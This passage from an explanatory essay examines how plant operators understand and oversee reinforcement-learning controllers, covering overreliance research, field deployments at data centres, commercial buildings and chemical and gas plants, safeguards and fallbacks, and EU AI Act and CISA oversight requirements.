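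Explanations are most dangerous when they look equally convincing in every situation, as charts showing how much each input contributed to the controller's decision do. An operator who takes such a chart as a sign that the controller can handle the situation would be safer without the chart.

One way to reduce overreliance on an AI is to make people think before they see its answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such designs with 199 people, including one in which people had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. The designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A plant that chose its displays by operator satisfaction could therefore easily choose one that does less to reduce overreliance.

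During an upset, operators may not have time to commit to an answer first, so the method seems better suited to training and quiet shifts. An operator could predict the controller's next move a few times each shift and then see what it does, which would also show engineers where operators' mental models are wrong. Operators may need many repetitions to improve, since Anderson and colleagues' participants predicted 14 decisions this way without clearly improving.

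Anderson and colleagues suggest limiting the workload by showing explanations only on request. At four of their 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people without an explanation already predicted correctly, so most of them needed no help. But people ask for an explanation only when they know they are confused, so the participants who were sure the agent would defend its friend had no reason to ask. A display could partly make up for this by offering an explanation whenever the controller does something unusual for the conditions.

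Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose reserving decision support for situations where operators lack time for ordinary procedures, and encouraging them to work through the procedures otherwise. This would preserve some of their understanding of the plant. But operators would then see the system's advice mainly in emergencies, with little experience of when it is wrong, which is close to the situation Bainbridge warned about. Regular simulator sessions that include some bad advice would give them that experience without risk to the plant.

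They also suggest a what-if display that shows the consequences of following a recommendation, much like the one the pulp-mill operators wanted.

### Testing operators with a running controller

None of the studies described here tests working operators supervising an RL controller that comes with explanations and runs in closed loop, meaning that the controller moves the valves itself and the operator decides whether to intervene. The students at the formaldehyde plant received advice, the mill operators worked with forecasts, and the people in the games could only watch.

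Experiments with operators are hard to run because few plants have 60 operators who know the same unit. An experiment needs about 30 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Anderson and colleagues' descriptions. With six in each group, it would reliably detect only effects more than twice that size.

Researchers need fewer operators if each one works both with and without the explanation, on different upsets and in varying order. If a person's two scores are moderately correlated, about 15 to 20 operators would be enough. The simulated control rooms that Lindscheid and colleagues and Ranjan and Kaisare built for MPC would suit such a test, with a neural policy in place of the MPC.

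The upsets would have to include some where the controller is right but looks wrong, and some where it is failing but appears to be working. Researchers could then count unnecessary and missed takeovers separately, and ask participants to predict the controller's next move at several points. They should also repeat the test some weeks later, because Anderson and colleagues' sessions lasted two hours, while an operator may have to remember how a controller behaves in an upset that happens once in several years.

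## What operators receive in plants that run learned controllers

Companies have installed learned controllers in data centres, large buildings and chemical plants without waiting for experiments on how well operators understand them. Published accounts describe savings and safeguards in some detail but rarely mention what appears on the operator's screen. Most come from the companies that built or sold the controllers, so the reported results call for some caution.

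### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google developed a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and made the changes themselves. Gamble and Gao report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that operators learned some new practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But operators said the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. In 2018 the companies announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly.

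Every five minutes, the controller reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. An optimiser then picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet the safety constraints.

A bare neural policy makes no such predictions. Suppose the networks predict 500 kW and 21 °C with the present settings, and 470 kW and 23 °C with slower fans. The controller slows the fans if the limit is 24 °C but leaves them alone if it is 22 °C. An operator who could see these predictions would know what the controller expected and which limit mattered. Gamble and Gao don't say whether operators saw such predictions.

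The data centre's learned controller has eight safety mechanisms, including discarding actions when it has low confidence in its predictions. It checks the remaining actions against a list of constraints that the operators defined, and the data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own list. If the controller violates a constraint anyway, the system automatically moves to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over smoothly.

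Operators who write the constraints know some of what the controller won't do, but the constraints don't tell them which of the permitted actions it will choose. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said it was amazing to see the system use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. The surprise was welcome, but an operator might not have known that at the time.

Gamble and Gao report that savings grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. These are the company's own figures, measured against the data centres' past performance, and the short article doesn't show how much of the improvement came from other changes.

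Little independent evidence has appeared since. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling controller as confirmed RL, because it might be a form of predictive control. A later paper from DeepMind and Google calls its own algorithm RL and describes the data-centre algorithm as similar. The label matters less to an operator than whether the controller makes predictions that the display could show.

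### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. The controller operated the chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning, at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The controller chooses 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers. Every five minutes it generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations. For each one, ten neural networks predict the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value that each of 24 constrained measurements will reach. The controller discards combinations that would probably break a limit. It normally picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted power use,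 after adding a penalty where the networks disagree.

Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the learned controller's settings took effect only after the building's operator enabled them with a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or couldn't find any permitted action. Staff at Trane or at DeepMind and Google could also turn the learned controller off, and Trane then had to use the switch again to resume. Luo and colleagues don't describe any display of the predictions for operators.

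Operators would have found this controller hard to learn by watching alone. Engineers retrained its networks every day. The controller also experimented in 5 per cent of its decisions, choosing a promising option with an uncertain outcome to collect useful data. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 experiments a day. Unless the display marked the experiments, an operator who saw an odd move couldn't tell whether it was one of them or the move the controller estimated to be best.

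Some of the controller's correct settings also looked like violations. The temperature of the main water supply had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), and warmer water within that limit saved energy. One chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply. The controller learned this and set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave exactly 45 °F at the main sensor. An operator who knew the limit but not the sensor error would reasonably have wanted to correct the setting. If a technician later recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setting could exceed the limit until the networks had learned the change.

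Because the engineers tested the controller's predictions, they understood it much better than the operators could. Early versions of the networks often made predictions that didn't depend on the settings at all. The rule-based controller had left many settings unchanged in the training data, so the networks could predict well without learning what those settings did, and ordinary accuracy measures didn't reveal the problem.

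Luo and colleagues therefore changed one setting at a time and compared the predicted effect with what cooling experts and past data suggested. In one test, they moved a chiller's temperature setting half a degree up or down from 42 °F and checked the predicted change in energy use. They eventually combined a few dozen of these checks into one score, which became the main criterion for installing a new model. In effect, they were checking the network's gains as an engineer would check an MPC's.

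They couldn't type in a correct gain directly, though, so they restricted which measurements each part of the network could use. Later they trained the network only on data from the learned controller's own runs, which had more varied settings. They sometimes accepted less accurate predictions overall to better capture the effects of the settings. They also left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules, because that decision required looking two hours ahead.

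Setting the limits also took a lot of work. The engineers and building managers agreed on 59 constraints for the settings and 24 for the measurements. The managers had never had to write down their requirements so exactly, and some combinations of constraints left the controller with no permitted action. The engineers compared the controller's decisions with those of the old rules and found other constraints that were too tight.

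The learned controller saved 9 per cent of the energy at the university and 13 per cent at the mixed-use complex. It alternated daily with the rule-based controller, which engineers had tuned beforehand, for about three months at each site. The analysis compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. This comparison is much fairer than Google's earlier one, although the companies still made it themselves. The survey of RL in economics points out that the evidence comes from two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

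### Yokogawa's controllers in chemical and gas plants

The Japanese purification tower from the first section is a butadiene distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi. Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on the column by hand. The learned controller moves both valves to hold the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat, which neither PID nor the plant's more advanced conventional control had managed.

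Yokogawa, which makes control systems, handed over control in stages. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an article based on interviews with plant staff, describes them as follows:

1. The controller trained on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers evaluated and refined it using the plant's data and staff knowledge. Operators typed the valve positions it proposed into the control system themselves.
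3. After safety checks, the controller moved the valves directly.

The second stage let operators compare each proposed move with their own judgement, but the AI still surprised them later. During the 35-day trial of direct control in early 2022, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. A longer second stage might have helped, but the article doesn't say how long it lasted.

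The calls also show that a switch is useful only if operators feel free to use it. These operators apparently wanted permission first, perhaps because the trial was prominent. In a fast upset, calling first could take too long.

Staff now say they are comfortable with the controller and learn new techniques by watching it. One of them puts its reliability at "100%". This is worrying because calibrated trust depends on knowing when a controller might fail. The plant does have separate safety equipment, and staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. For these valves, that presumably means adjusting them by hand again, and operators may be out of practice after several years.

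Yokogawa (2023) says the controller ran stably through summer and winter and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The percentage refers only to steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level. Both claims come from a joint press release by the two companies.

The companies' accounts also differ on whether the controller changed after a maintenance shutdown. According to the press release, the same control model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The interview article says that a new version, with better stability, started in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns or different changes. But if the controller changed after the first trial, operators needed to know which of their observations from those 35 days still applied.

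A later installation covers a larger process. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated RL controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses an amine solution to absorb acidic gases from natural gas.

The engineers again trained the controllers on a simulator first, then introduced them to one part of the unit after another. Engineer Live reports that the plant kept its existing interlocks and that operators had to intervene by hand much less often. It puts preliminary savings at 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam and about 5 per cent in power. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* adds that a detailed evaluation was still under way. None of these reports describes what operators see. With several controllers acting on one process, an operator would also need to know which one made a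 move and whether the others were responding to it.

Learned control may soon reach many more control rooms. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced that the company's standard control system would include AI functions from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary published without human review, says that operators can follow the learned controller from their usual console, as they would a PID loop.

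If that is right, operators will at least find the setpoint, measurement and valve position where they expect them. But a familiar display may lead them to expect PID behaviour and to mistake a correct early move by the controller for a fault.

### A heating network at a research factory

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt reported a less favorable result in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. They examined a neural policy that ran the heating network of the university's research factory. The network has a gas boiler, two units that generate both heat and electricity, and a heat store that the controller can charge or discharge.

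Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three options for each of these four components, which gives 81 possible combinations. It could switch a generating unit off only after the unit had run for three hours. Local controllers still operated the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of a separate buffer tank left the range from 45 to 85 °C in production mode, the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range. The policy then resumed automatically. Without a clear sign of which controller was active, an operator could therefore make mode errors.

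| Measure | Rules, simulated (90 days) | RL, simulated (90 days) | Rules, real (3 days) | RL, real (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time of the generating units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

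In the simulator, RL cut operating costs by 18 per cent. On the real network, it cost slightly more to run than the rule-based controller and left the heating water considerably further below its target temperature. Each controller ran for only three days and the two runs started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost means little, though the larger temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss.

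The researchers had adjusted the simulator to match measurements from the factory. Over two days, the simulated total electricity and gas use came within about 6 per cent of the measured values. But some of the adjusted parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the simulator or the measurements still contained errors.

The policy's strategy was unusual too. It kept the heat store permanently active, frequently switched it between charging and discharging, and never used the second generating unit. This made the temperature more stable but didn't take advantage of changes in the electricity price. The researchers suspect three causes: the policy received no forecasts, the reward gave too little weight to long-term costs, and the discount factor discounted later savings too heavily.

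An operator used to the old rules would probably have asked why one unit was always off. An attribution for a single decision couldn't have explained that, because the pattern came from how engineers had set up the training. The researchers expect that such differences could make operators less willing to accept a policy, but they don't report testing this.

### What stood in for explanation

The safeguards in these plants mostly help operators intervene safely. They do less to help operators predict the controller's next action or recognise situations it can't handle.

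A controller with a small job is also easier to predict. With two valves and one liquid level, an operator has only a few trends to watch and can eventually learn some of the controller's typical responses. This is much harder with the chiller plant's 12 settings.

Limits on actions work even if nobody understands the policy. Suppose engineers let a learned policy choose any heat input up to 400 kW for the heated tank. With inlet water at 20 °C and the normal flow, the tank can't get hotter than about 77 °C, which is below its limit of 90 °C. A safety assessor can check this with a simple calculation, without examining the network. But if the flow halves, the same 400 kW could boil the water, so the plant still needs its separate shutdown system.

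Such a limit doesn't catch a poor decision within the permitted range. If the policy supplies 350 kW instead of 280, the tank settles at 70 °C, which may ruin the product without activating any limit or alarm. The research factory had a similar gap. Its fallback responded to the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank, while the supply shortfall was measured at the top. The water could therefore stay well below its target without triggering the fallback. Operators need to know what the controller should be achieving in order to notice this kind of failure.

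A fallback controller is valuable partly because operators already understand it. They can predict what will happen after they switch to it, which they couldn't do if the replacement were another neural policy. But it has to cope with the state the plant is in when it takes over. If the learned controller has emptied the heat store before failing, the old rules start without their usual reserve. When the fallback is a person, as it probably is at Yokkaichi, the safeguard has to include regular practice at manual control.

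A staged handover can reveal gross errors before the controller has any authority, but it is unlikely to cover rare events. An upset that occurs once every two years has only about a 5 per cent chance of occurring during a 35-day trial. Operators can finish the trial with good reason to trust the controller in ordinary operation and still not know how it would respond to a failed pump. The simulator can include such failures, and letting operators watch those runs would be an easy addition to the handover.

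Engineers reviewing a controller can find faults that no operator could see, such as the cooling networks that ignored their own settings, but operators don't learn the results unless someone tells them. A short list of the tested relationships, such as how many chillers the controller should run at low load, would give operators something to compare with the controller's behaviour. After each retraining, the engineers could tell them which items had changed.

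### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to detect malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the danger of over-reliance, override the system, and bring it to a safe stop.

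Operators at the plants described here can already override and stop the controllers. The plants have published much less about whether operators understand the controllers' limitations. Article 14 treats this understanding as a separate requirement.

Many industrial controllers will probably fall outside Article 14, because it covers only high-risk systems. In the Act as adopted in 2024, one group of high-risk systems is safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned program that shuts down a pump to protect a water main could qualify, but a policy that only saves steam, with separate interlocks protecting the equipment, probably wouldn't.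 A plant that makes ingredients for rubber isn't in any of the listed sectors.

Another group covers AI in products that fall under certain EU safety laws, such as the law on pressure equipment. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure would endanger people or property, so a controller with no independent protection behind it is more likely to count as one. Interlocks that make a plant safer may therefore also free it from the legal duty to ensure that operators understand the controller.

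These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Official guidance on industrial AI is broader but not binding. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in the US and six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance explicitly includes RL in its definition of machine learning and states that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary".

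The agencies advise companies to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". They warn that when AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". The direct controllers at Google and Yokkaichi fit this advice only loosely, because people there can intervene but don't approve each action. Requiring approval for each action would bring back the workload that led Google's operators to ask for direct AI control.

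CISA and its partners also say it is vital for companies to know "the states where an AI system can fail". They recommend logging the system's inputs and outputs, training staff to check its output against other sensors, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

The agencies encourage companies to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but add that "it is an open question whether these techniques would be adequate for OT environments". Neither the agencies nor Article 14 specifies how a company should test whether its operators understand a controller, although prediction and takeover tests in a simulator would suit that purpose.
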